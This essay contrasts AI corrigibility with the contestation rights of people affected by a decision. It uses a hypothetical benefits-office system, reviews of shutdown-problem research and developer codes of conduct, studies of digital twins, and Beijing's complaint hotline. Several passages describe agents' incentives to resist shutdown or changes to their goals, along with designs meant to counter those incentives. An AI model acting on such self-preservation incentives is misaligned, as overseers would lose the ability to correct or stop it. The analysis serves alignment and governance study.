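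Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, partly closed this gap with a safety layer that designers can add to a utility-maximising agent, however advanced. The layer counteracts the agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and the agent develops an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes" and demonstrated it in simulations. In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the safety features.

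### Declining to compare a long run with a short one

Indifference is fragile because a small reward for either option is enough to end it. In 2024, in work on what he calls the shutdown problem, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a sturdier basis for deference. His agents have incomplete preferences, like those of the tenant who could not rank a flat near her mother against a cheaper one near her work. If she were exactly indifferent, a £5 cut in the rent of one flat would make her prefer it, but because she finds the flats incomparable, she still has no preference after the cut.

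Thornley applies this to how long a system runs before someone shuts it down. The agent prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It prefers a ten-day run with 900 correct payments to a ten-day run with 800. But it has no preference between a ten-day run and a twenty-day run, even if someone adds a few correct payments to one of them. On Thornley's account, such an agent won't give anything up to make a late shutdown more likely than an early one, and it still works hard for as long as it runs.

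Thornley and colleagues also devised a way to train for this. The agent does the same task many times, and its reward is smaller when it chooses a run length it has often chosen before. It does best by picking the length at random and then performing as well as possible within it. They tested the method on simple agents moving around small simulated grids, and a system that runs a benefits office would be far more complex.

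The standard objection is that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. Someone could offer the tenant a series of swaps, none of which she has a preference against, and leave her with a plainly worse flat than she started with. Defenders reply that she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. Experiments on small grids can't show whether training would preserve the gaps in an advanced agent's preferences or gradually close them.

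Thornley's proposal also covers less than Soares and colleagues asked for, since it concerns only shutdown. An appeals panel wants the March wage figure replaced and the claim recalculated, and rarely wants the housing system switched off. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down may still prefer to keep its own method of calculating wages.

### Putting obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, gives the system positive reasons to obey. It replaces the single reward with five separate ones in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the human's access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The second reward gives the system a direct reason to mend the loose wire, since doing so preserves the human's access to the switch.

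The weights on the goals enforce their ranking. Suppose the task reward can never exceed 1 and ignoring an order subtracts 10. Then no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring an order. The task reward must be limited because an unlimited reward could eventually outweigh any penalty. The ranking is also why the system keeps deferring as it learns. Even if it is 99.9% sure an order is mistaken, it still loses more by ignoring the order than it could gain.

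Nayebi proves exact corrigibility for a single round of the off-switch game. A further theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, which was one of the requirements that utility indifference failed to meet. Under this theorem, even if the system has learned each of the five goals slightly wrong and plans slightly badly, the probability that it breaks a safety rule stays below a known limit, and people still benefit overall.

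The paper also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. Such a method would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in general. However, it is possible and computationally practical to certify corrigibility for a fixed, finite period.

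All of these designs incur the loss that the off-switch game predicts for a confident system that waits for a fallible person. Designers accept this loss because they don't trust the system's confidence.

The designs also change whom the system obeys. In the off-switch game, the system served the person at the switch and deferred to her because she knew her own interests. Soares and colleagues gave the shutdown button to the programmers. Holtman defines a corrigible agent as one that won't resist "authorized parties" who alter its goals and constraints. Once deference no longer depends on what a person knows about her own interests, the system's builders have to specify whose orders it should follow.

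### What developers tell their models

Companies that build large AI models now publish such lists. They write their rules on deference in ordinary language, in documents intended to shape how the models behave, and don't train the models as players of assistance games. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2022 that nobody knew where in a neural network's training to insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell replied that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, which future AI might combine with more programmable methods.

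The *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is Microsoft AI's draft code for its own MAI family of models. A six-week public consultation on it opened on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a commentary for organisations that deploy AI, sets out the code's main clauses. Models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. When working autonomously, they must stop at an agreed point and get fresh authorisation to continue. A model must fail at its task if it could succeed only by seriously violating the code.

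That last clause puts the task at the bottom, as Nayebi's ranking does. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft counts any violation of the code as a failure, to address the concern that AI may go to dangerous lengths to finish a job. The model's duty to accept shutdown doesn't depend on whether it is uncertain, so learning more doesn't end that duty.

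The draft's practical force is still limited. When Microsoft published it, the company was not using it to train its models, and planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027. According to Hennis, Microsoft describes the document as a north star, not a guarantee of how models perform today. It doesn't apply to other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a housing authority renting one of them would get none of these commitments.

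The draft also ranks the code first, the policies of operators (the organisations that build products on the models) second, and the preferences of users third. At the housing authority, the managers are the operator and the clerk who types in claims is the user. A tenant is neither, so her preferences have no place in the ranking unless the authority gives her a chat window, and even then they come third.

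Another clause affects the tenant more directly. It gives no authority by default to tool outputs, files, web pages and messages from other AI systems. This is a sensible defence against people who hide instructions in documents to hijack a model, but her letter of appeal also reaches the system as a file. If she writes "stop this deduction until somebody has checked my wages", the model may treat her sentence as evidence about her case, but it has no duty to obey it. The ranking does not change the authority's legal and contractual obligations, so any right she has to stop the deduction must come from outside the code.

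Other developers use a similar structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for prioritising and reconciling conflicting instructions. It also describes human safety and human rights as paramount to the company's mission, which in principle covers people who never give the model an instruction. But that commitment alone doesn't give them anywhere to send a complaint.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. It favours care and practical wisdom over a fixed list of correct values, and aims for Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules Anthropic might write. This would resemble the sovereign approach if the constitution didn't also ask Claude not to undermine human oversight, however confident Claude is. That request assumes that good values and good information won't be enough to make a model defer, as the argument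 about the three theories concluded.

### An overseer's correction and a tenant's challenge

Suppose the authority's managers tell the system to ignore letters about lodgers' rent. The system complies at once, records the change for the auditors and would let the engineers switch it off halfway through. This violates neither the requirements set out by Soares and colleagues nor the shutdown clauses in Microsoft's draft. Yet when a tenant whose lodger moved out in May writes three times to say she no longer receives the rent, the system files her letters and keeps deducting the money.

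The system ignores her because it is perfectly corrigible. Corrigibility lets people designated by the builders or owners correct a system, whereas contestation is open to everyone a decision affects. This difference is easy to miss in the theory of corrigibility because most of its examples contain only one human. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges in an aside that the argument about fully updated deference ignores the existence of more than one person. When a model contains one person, that person is the overseer, the owner and the person affected, so protecting their off switch protects them in every role. At the housing authority, different people hold these roles, and some of them want opposite things.

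Making the system corrigible to all 1,000 tenants would not solve the problem. A correction is an order that the system is supposed to accept without judging its merits. If every tenant could give such orders, one angry tenant could stop everybody's rent support, and two neighbours disputing a shared bill could issue contradictory instructions all day. A challenge, by contrast, is a claim supported by reasons. A tenant may say that her lodger has left and that the deduction is therefore wrong, and the authority may check and find that the lodger is still there. She is entitled to an answer, and to a change if she is right. She needs somebody other than the managers to decide the dispute, but she does not need control over the whole system.

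Contestation still depends on corrigibility. If the panel upholds the tenant's appeal, the managers have to apply the ruling to the system. A system that resisted changes to how it counts income would block the ruling at that step. But corrigibility only ensures that the system accepts the managers' changes. If the managers decline to apply the ruling, a corrigible system will keep counting income as before, because it obeys them and not the panel.

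The authority could shorten the route by making the panel one of the authorised parties, with power over the managers in any case under appeal. The designs allow this because they take the list of authorised parties as given, and their results hold for whoever is on it. But none of the designs gives the managers a reason to add the panel to the list.

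## How well objections can be predicted

In planning to close the appeals office, the managers assume that their system can predict which tenants would object. An objection is one person's answer to one decision, so most of the relevant evidence comes from tests of whether AI can reproduce particular people's answers.

### From a file to a forecast

The authority already holds each tenant's claim, wages, letters and earlier appeals, and it could add survey answers or an interview. A model turns these data into a predicted response. A group model learns how tenants in general react to a kind of decision, and makes the same forecast for tenants with similar files. An individual model is meant to capture how one tenant differs from others.

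Reward models, which score an AI system's possible outputs by how much people would like them, can be fitted to a whole population or to one user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares a user's own scoring rule with one fitted to the population and one fitted to a random other user. How much better the user's own rule does than the other user's shows how much the model has learned about that user in particular. Predicting an individual's preferences is still hard. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge which answer suits a given user, and even the best frontier model stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain.

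A digital twin is a more ambitious individual model. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), developers build it from one person's real responses so that it can answer new questions as that person would, but it always loses some of the detail. Many twins need no special training. Developers turn the person's survey answers or interview into text, give it to a general-purpose language model, and ask the model to answer the next question as that person.

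Predictions also depend on which responses a model is trained on. Appeal files record only who appealed, so a tenant who was too afraid of her landlord to appeal looks the same as a satisfied one. A model that matched the files perfectly could still wrongly predict that she had no objection.

The model outputs the probability that someone will object, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the system changes a decision. If missing an objector is c times as bad as making a needless change, the system should change the decision when the probability is above 1/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% if managers think the two errors are equally bad, and 20% if they think a miss is four times as bad. Choosing c requires a judgement about tenants' interests and public money, which the model's estimate does not provide.

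### Fifty objectors among 1,000 tenants

Suppose 50 of the authority's 1,000 tenants would object to their decisions. The system flags 75 tenants, of whom 45 are among the 50.

| | Would object | Would not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 920 | 925 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system finds 90% of the objectors, and 60% of the tenants it flags would really have objected. These figures are better measures of whether the forecasts are useful than the system's accuracy. It is right about 965 tenants, or 96.5%, but a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 950.

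Thirty tenants get a change they would not have asked for. If each change adds £40 a month, the changes cost the authority £14,400 a year, and tenants whose original figure was correct may have to pay the money back.

The five missed tenants receive their original decisions. The system typically misses people because nothing in their files suggests a problem. One of the five might be a cleaner who works for cash in private homes, and no payroll record shows that two households have stopped employing her. These five need an appeal most, because the system has already changed the other 45 decisions. A lower threshold might catch some of the five, but it would also lead to more needless changes.

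### Tests on real people

The best-known test is reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. A language model used each person's record to predict withheld answers. In the original version, its predictions matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when retested.

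The researchers have since rerun the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Given only demographic facts such as age and party, it predicted 60.4% of the survey answers correctly, about the same as the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. With the interview and other survey answers, it reached 72.8%. The participants themselves repeated 79.5% of their answers, so the added personal data closed about two-thirds of the gap between choosing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. An open model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. Decision trees, a much older statistical method, reached 72.6% when trained on other participants' answers, so an authority with a good archive of such answers may not need a language model.

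Predictions were less accurate for the economic games. Interviews and surveys did not improve them, and none of the prompted simulations was closer to people's choices than the average choice was. An appeal over rent is also a choice with money at stake, so success in predicting answers to opinion questions may not carry over to it.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins of 2,058 Americans, each of whom answered 500 questions. On withheld tasks, with partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 71.7%. People who repeated the tasks scored 81.7% at matching their own earlier answers. The twins' score was therefore 88% of the human score, but random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the human score.

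Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share news articles. On a similar measure of accuracy, the full twins scored 0.748, twins built from demographic facts alone 0.746, the language model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and those of the people they modelled averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

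The forecasts in the housing example correlate with actual objections at 0.72, which is far better than this. If the correlation were 0.20 and the system still flagged 75 tenants, it would find about 15 of the 50 objectors and make about 60 needless changes. Wage records may well predict appeals better than personality tests predict answers to new studies, but the authority would have to show this with its own tenants.

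### Why averages are easier

A system could correctly predict that 50 tenants will object but name the wrong 50. The managers could use the total to plan staffing for the appeals office, but they couldn't use the names to correct any letters. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly reassigning predictions among people doesn't change the average. In their reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies, they found that digital twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average.

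Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much of the difference between people's answers language models capture. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. In all four datasets, predicting the average for everyone scored better than the language model did.

Random answering doesn't explain this, because 61% of the variation in participants' deviations persisted when they answered the same questions again about four weeks later. Most of the stable part was specific to how a particular person answered a particular question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. On the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older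 GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning made the predictions more varied but didn't make them match individuals any better.

Objections are mostly deviations of this kind. Most tenants accept the decisions they receive, and those who don't often have a reason that applies only to one figure in their own letter.

Park and colleagues probably got much better results than these partly because of the questions they used. The General Social Survey asks mostly about attitudes, and the simulations could draw on answers to related questions. Ahn and colleagues also found that the model recovered far more individual detail on questions about support for policies than on others. Forecasts seem to work best when the record already contains something close to the answer.

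Newer systems still predict unfamiliar kinds of behaviour less accurately. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) introduces Chiron, a model built to predict individuals' behaviour from their records. For people it had not seen before, Chiron predicted 52% of withheld answers correctly, compared with 39–43% for rival models. For four kinds of behaviour it had not been trained to predict, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 31–37% for the rivals.

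HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, measures how well a model that knows someone's views can predict their response to changed circumstances. It uses interviews with 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives best scores of 78% for inferring people's current beliefs and 69% for predicting their answers in new situations. The participants' own consistency over two weeks was 86%. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change, no better than chance. When it predicted a change, it usually got the direction right.

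*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) more directly tests whether models can predict objections. It studies Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and UMA, the system through which token holders vote on disputed results. Language models with access to public information agreed closely with the final rulings on disputes, but they could not reliably predict from the text of a market's rules which markets people would dispute. This shows that a model can be good at matching rulings without being able to predict disputes. The models had no information about the traders, however, so a system with personal files might do better.

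### Whose objections the forecasts miss

A system can have a good overall score and still serve one group badly. Suppose 40 of the 50 objecting tenants have regular jobs and full files, and the system finds 39 of them. The other ten have irregular work and thin files, and it finds six. It has found 45 of the 50 tenants overall, but 98% of the first group and 60% of the second.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports how well language models predicted survey respondents' votes in three US presidential elections. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85% of individual votes correctly and missed the overall Democratic share by only 3 percentage points. Yet it put the Democratic share 11 points too low among men and among voters with no more than a high school education, and about 14 points too high among Native American voters, a group of only 89 respondents.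 The model exaggerated real differences between groups, predicting a gender gap more than three times the actual one.

Obvious remedies did not reliably work. Running the model five times and taking the majority answer changed almost nothing, because the model nearly always repeated the same mistake. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised the error for Native American voters from 12 to 26 points. Removing gender or education from the profile helped, but removing race increased the average error across racial groups, so the authority could not make its forecasts fair simply by deleting every sensitive field.

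Other tests find large errors for different groups. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or less moderate politics. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that surveys of digital twins were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of the field, adds older people and groups under-represented online to the list. It also cites evidence that a model imitating a group's members often sounds more like an outsider's idea of them than like the members themselves. A tenant who doesn't fit the stereotype of people like her is therefore at particular risk of being predicted wrongly.

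Better data can narrow these gaps. In Park and colleagues' rerun, combining interviews with surveys cut the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. But all the participants spoke English and had agreed to a two-hour interview, so the study can't show how well forecasts work for tenants who can't read the appeal form.

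Some of the twins' errors also lean towards acceptance. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% refused, but only 4% of their twins did. Peng and colleagues found that twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their humans, so an authority that uses twins to predict objections to automated decisions could underestimate them. The errors don't always lean this way, since 74% of the twins opposed an increase in deportations that about 45% of the people supported.

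### Delegates that speak for a person

An AI delegate takes part in a decision on someone's behalf, so its forecasts of that person's views become input to the decision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes giving each citizen control of a personal AI agent that could vote for them. At the housing authority, each tenant's delegate might comment on a draft rule about lodgers' rent. How well the delegate predicts the tenant's views does not settle whether its agreement would bind the tenant.

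*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good delegate by its effect on the outcome. A delegate represents a person well if the results are worth as much to the participants, on average, as those she would have brought about herself, even if it doesn't use her words.

Researchers tested whether language models could write people's objections for them, using data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models on most of these exchanges to write the criticisms, then tested them on people and questions left out of the training. Replacing one person's criticism, or everyone's,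 with the models' versions reduced the estimated value of the final statement little or not at all. Another model produced these estimates, and no participants rated the results.

In one exchange, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The smaller trained delegate wrote that it agreed with the draft, and that it captured the nuances of the issue. The larger one included the warning. If the authority relied on the smaller delegate, it would record this person as satisfied.

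The definition may not count that as a failure. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms, so replacing one person's comments makes little difference. If a process ignores lone objectors, a delegate that never objects can produce the same outcome as the person it represents, and so pass the test. The researchers say they built the delegates for simulation, not to replace human accountability in decisions.

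On Habermolt, a public website, a delegate interviews its user, keeps a written record of her views, and joins debates when she is away. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found in *Habermolt* that opinions the delegates wrote on their own resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that delegates wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive, which fits what Ahn and colleagues found about richer descriptions of people.

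Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the statement most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked what their agents wrote. An authority that took their silence as proof of accuracy would be making the same mistake as one that assumes every tenant who didn't appeal was satisfied.

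### What perfect forecasts would settle

If the housing system improved until it flagged exactly the 50 tenants who would object, nobody would be missed or get a needless change. The argument that forecasts overlook people would then fail, at least while the authority could still check the forecasts. Checking them becomes harder once the authority stops receiving complaints.

But a forecast that a tenant will object need not include her reasons. The system may predict with certainty that two tenants would object without identifying that it used one tenant's old wages and counted the other's adult son as a lodger. The two errors need different corrections. If the system raises both payments until it no longer predicts a complaint, both errors remain in the tenants' records. It could also predict reasons, as the delegates do when they write criticisms, but the authority would have to test those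 predictions separately because they can be wrong even when the forecast of an objection is right.

The forecast also depends on what the system assumes the tenant has been told. Suppose 50 tenants would object to the authority's usual letter, which gives only the amount of support. If the letter also showed the wages and household members used in the calculation, 120 tenants would spot something wrong and object. Even if the system could predict exactly who would object to each letter, that would not determine which letter it should assume. At present, the managers choose the letter.

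## Resolving complaints before anyone complains

Beijing, a city of more than 21 million people, already deals with some complaints in advance. In January 2019 its government reorganised the public hotline, 12345, under a reform called *Jiesu Jiban* ("Swift Response to Public Complaints"). Residents ring about problems such as blocked drains, noise, parking and heating, and the city scores local officials on how they respond. Since 2021 it has also searched the records of past calls for common problems, so that officials can fix them before more people ring. Unlike the housing authority, Beijing forecasts kinds of problems rather than individual objectors, but its experience shows how acting before people complain changes what officials do and what they can learn from their data.

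### From a phone call to a score

*Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) traces one complaint through the system. A resident, called Mr Wang in the paper, rang at 10:02 one morning to report rubbish outside a factory. An operator assigned the call to one of 2,245 categories, and the software displayed the regulations that applied. By 10:11 the town government responsible for the site had accepted the case. The next day its staff inspected the site, and village representatives cleared the rubbish. An official phoned Mr Wang and recorded him saying he was satisfied. Then the hotline phoned him and asked whether the department had contacted him, whether it had solved the problem and how satisfied he was.

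Officials have seven days to deal with most requests. They have two hours for the most urgent, 24 hours for water, electricity, gas and heating, and up to 30 days for complex problems that involve several departments.

The hotline phones some callers back and uses their answers to grade every local office each month. The score is the average of the office's response, resolution and satisfaction rates (Wei, Wang and colleagues, *“Honor List” and “Shame Roll”*, 2022). An office that contacted everyone, solved 83.2% of the problems and satisfied 80.5% of the callers would score 87.9. The city's party secretary then announces the ten best offices on an honor list and the ten worst on a shame roll. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues report that one street's party secretary had to attend six interviews in a week to explain a low ranking.

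### Fixing problems before people ring

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Pioneers Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2024) describes a shift from reacting to complaints to "preemptive governance and problem-solving". Each year the city picks the most frequent and complex problems from its call records and devotes each month to one theme. Street lamps were among the first themes, in 2021. The plan separated broken lamps from streets that had none, put one department in charge with seven others to help, and set "work completed, shining lamps" as the endpoint. Two researchers at Renmin University, writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, say that the scheme has tackled more than 70 problems since 2021 and produced over 500 policy measures.

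Local offices also pre-empt complaints on their own initiative. Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, describe a district that expected complaints about noise and dripping air conditioners in the summer of 2019 and formed a task force in June to inspect housing compounds. A street official said that before the reform they investigated noise when somebody rang, but now "we send teams out in June" so that fewer people ring in July.

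Accommodation is most attractive here because it also helps people who would never have phoned. A new street lamp, for example, helps everyone who walks under it. According to the Beijing Forum on SRPC's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024), a report from a conference on the reform, a retired teacher phoned because she could not find a nursing home for her mother-in-law. Other residents raised similar cases, and government departments set up more than 1,000 neighbourhood eldercare stations.

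But Beijing has never closed its hotline, which would be the equivalent of closing the appeals office. Residents made more than 11 million calls in 2020, and the hotline handled about 25 million requests in 2025. The city chooses each year's themes from the previous year's calls, so its pre-emptive work depends on people continuing to complain.

### What the official figures measure

According to the conference report, the city's resolution rate rose from 53% to 97% over the first six years, and its satisfaction rate from 65% to 97.3%. CGTN's more recent figures are 97.3% and 97.7%. Official accounts aren't entirely consistent, since an earlier page from the Beijing Municipal Government gives 94% and 95%, while Li and colleagues put the resolution rate at 97% by the end of 2022. All of these figures cover only people who rang, leaving out residents who had a problem and kept quiet.

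Li and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that the service improved. Before the reform, a resident called for more than two weeks about a blocked storm drain while the district bureau and the local office each said it was the other's job. Under the new system, software assigns one office to lead each case, and a failure to cooperate lowers the scores of every office involved. At one meeting, the researchers watched a street director put the live scores on a screen and tell a bureau chief that his missing inspection report was lowering both their scores. Average resolution times fell from over 20 days to under five. The share of multi-department cases that officials resolved jointly rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022.

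These numbers also come from the city, and neither research team was fully independent of it. Li and colleagues held institutional positions inside the reform they studied, and Habich-Sobiegalla's team did its interviews for a project that the city commissioned. Still, the accounts of how offices stopped passing cases around are specific enough that cases probably did move faster.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the rankings themselves change behaviour. Using about 3,300 monthly scores from 333 local offices, they compared offices that barely made a list with offices that barely missed it. These offices are otherwise much alike, so the list probably caused any later difference between them. Offices on the shame roll improved more the following month, while offices on the honor list improved less. But the study measures improvement by the hotline score, which could rise either because an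 office fixed more drains or because it became better at getting good answers.

Li and colleagues warn that officials may choose quick fixes that close a case within seven days without addressing the cause. *官员晋升激励会影响政府回应性么？* (赵 and 孟, 2021) analysed 1.7 million calls to the Beijing hotline from 2018 and found that the promotion prospects of leading officials affected how their governments responded. Street and township offices tended to give procedural responses, while district governments tended to give substantive ones. *技术下乡与基层治理双重回应的生成* (吴, 2023) found that rural officials helped directly with simple, one-off requests but answered vague ones by following the procedure.

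Elsewhere in China, some officials have tried to influence survey answers directly. The newspaper article *花式“讨好评”，难获“真满意”* (2023) describes text messages urging residents to answer "very satisfied" if a surveyor called. One village handed out a sheet with 11 survey questions and the answers to give. Another local notice offered 100 to 300 yuan for a recording of a good answer, and six officials were later held to account. The article doesn't report any of this in Beijing, but officials there face the same temptation whenever a phone survey affects their careers.

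### Complaints that the hotline can't settle

The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) defines the scheme as covering issues "within its administrative purview". Officials told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that they receive many "unreasonable requests". The term covers challenges to school admissions and to the demolition of illegal buildings, as well as cases that officials regard as resolved but the complainant still disputes. Officials may therefore class a person's second complaint as unreasonable because it disputes the outcome of the first.

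The hotline accepts most of these calls. Officials could once dismiss a request they thought was baseless, but now a local office has to investigate it and write a report, so callers have gained something. But a town office can't rewrite the admissions policy or stop a demolition that the city has ordered. A dissatisfied caller can lower only the office's score, because the people who made the policy aren't scored.

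The city's leaders also decide how much each part of the score counts. During the pandemic, speed counted for 40% of the score for pandemic-related requests, compared with 20% for ordinary ones, and the caller's satisfaction counted for only 20%. In autumn 2022 residents flooded the hotline with complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care, and Li and colleagues say local offices had no capacity to resolve them. The Chinese online magazine Sixth Tone notes that in many Chinese cities the operators who took such calls did not work for the city government.

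A pre-emptive system built on these records will be much better at finding broken lamps than unpopular policies. The housing authority could have the same problem. If its appeal form has boxes for wages, household members and rent, ten years of files will contain thousands of disputes about those three figures and almost none about whether lodgers' rent should count as income.

### The complaint that nobody observes

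Suppose the district sends its teams out in June and noise complaints fall in July. The inspections may have worked, or July may have been cool and people kept their air conditioners off. Nobody can observe how many people would have complained if the teams hadn't gone out. The district could get a reasonable estimate of that number by comparing itself with similar districts that sent no teams, but this wouldn't identify any resident whose complaint the teams had prevented.

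Statisticians describe this with two potential outcomes for each tenant: whether she objects if the authority leaves its decision about her alone, and whether she objects if the authority changes it. The authority sees only one of these outcomes. Once it has changed the decision, it can't learn whether she would have objected to the original.

The earlier example had 1,000 tenants, of whom the system flagged 75. Compare a good system with a useless one, and assume that nobody objects after a change in her favour:

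| | Good system | Useless system |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have objected | 45 | 0 |
| Flagged, would not have objected | 30 | 75 |
| Not flagged, objects | 5 | 5 |
| Complaints the authority receives | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, the system prevented 45 complaints. In the second, only five tenants would have objected, and the system missed them all while changing 75 decisions that no one would have contested. The managers see five complaints either way. If they had received 50 complaints the year before, they could reasonably infer that the system was helping. But that comparison becomes less useful as wages, rents and rules change, and after several years of using the system, the managers have no recent year without it to compare with.

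Retraining makes the problem worse. The authority has to decide how to label the 75 changed cases before feeding them back into the model:

- If it records them as "no objection", the model learns that such decisions are acceptable and stops flagging them, so the old mistakes return.
- If it records them as "objection", the model never finds out that 30 of the changes were unnecessary.
- If it leaves them out, the model learns only from the 925 cases that its predecessor considered safe, and these contain just five objections.

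Leaving a random sample of flagged decisions unchanged would recover the missing information, but the affected tenants would have to accept those decisions or appeal.

This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with Beijing's street lamps, because an inspector can see whether a lamp works without waiting for a complaint. Some errors in rent support can also be checked directly. If the system used the wrong wage figure, for example, a payslip will prove it. The difficulty is most serious for judgements, such as whether an adult son who sleeps at home three nights a week belongs to the household. No inspection can settle that, and the main sign that the authority has judged badly is that people object.

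### People who ring and people who don't

Complaint records also give more weight to some people than to others, and a city that chooses its themes by counting calls will reproduce that imbalance. A township official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that certain residents raise the same demand again and again, and each call counts as a new case. Other residents have learned to phrase their complaints so that the software treats them as urgent.

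Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, tried to measure the imbalance in New York, where residents report problems to the city by contacting 311. To do this, they needed to find out where problems existed without relying on complaints. They chose heating and hot water, which landlords must provide in winter, and trained a model on the city's violation records from 2013 to 2016, using features such as a building's age, value, ownership and boiler. Then they compared its predictions for the winter of 2016–17 with tenants' complaints.

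| | No violation predicted | Violation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 98,526 buildings | 19,317 buildings |
| At least one complaint | 7,498 buildings | 14,652 buildings |

The 19,317 buildings with a predicted violation but no complaint suggest under-reporting. They were in neighbourhoods with higher unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English. The 7,498 buildings with complaints but no predicted violation were in neighbourhoods with higher rents and incomes, more graduates and more elderly people.

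The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The model was right about 75% of the time. It predicted violations in roughly 34,000 buildings, or 24% of the total, although the city had issued violations to only about 5% of buildings in the earlier winters. Many of the flagged buildings where nobody complained were therefore probably warm. Property value was also one of the strongest predictors, so the model may have overpredicted violations in poorer areas, which would exaggerate how much their residents underreport. And if inspectors mostly visit buildings where somebody has complained, the violation records underestimate problems in places where people don't complain. Kontokosta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of actual conditions to check the predictions against.

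An example with two estates shows the danger for the housing authority. Tenants on each estate receive 50 wrong decisions. Those on the first object to 60% of theirs, and those on the second, many of whom don't read English well, object to 20%. A system that learned from the appeal files could predict every one of these objections and correct 30 decisions on the first estate and 10 on the second. Complaints would fall to zero, but 60 wrong decisions would remain, 40 of them on the second estate.

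An ordinary appeals office would have corrected the same 40 decisions, so the inequality is no worse under pre-emption, but it is harder to notice because the absence of complaints now looks like proof that every decision is right. Pre-emption could reduce the inequality if the system looked for errors instead of forecasting complaints. Kontokosta and colleagues suggest a similar approach for New York, with preventive inspections and outreach in neighbourhoods that under-report. They add that a high rate of complaints from such a neighbourhood may signal a more pressing problem than the same rate elsewhere.

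### Changing what people expect

In the examples so far, people's standards were fixed and the authority only had to discover them. But an organisation that wants fewer objections can also lower people's standards. Townships in Beijing have a reason to want fewer calls of any kind, because a daily report ranks the ten that receive the most. When one township entered the top ten, its party secretary had to attend meetings with three party bodies.

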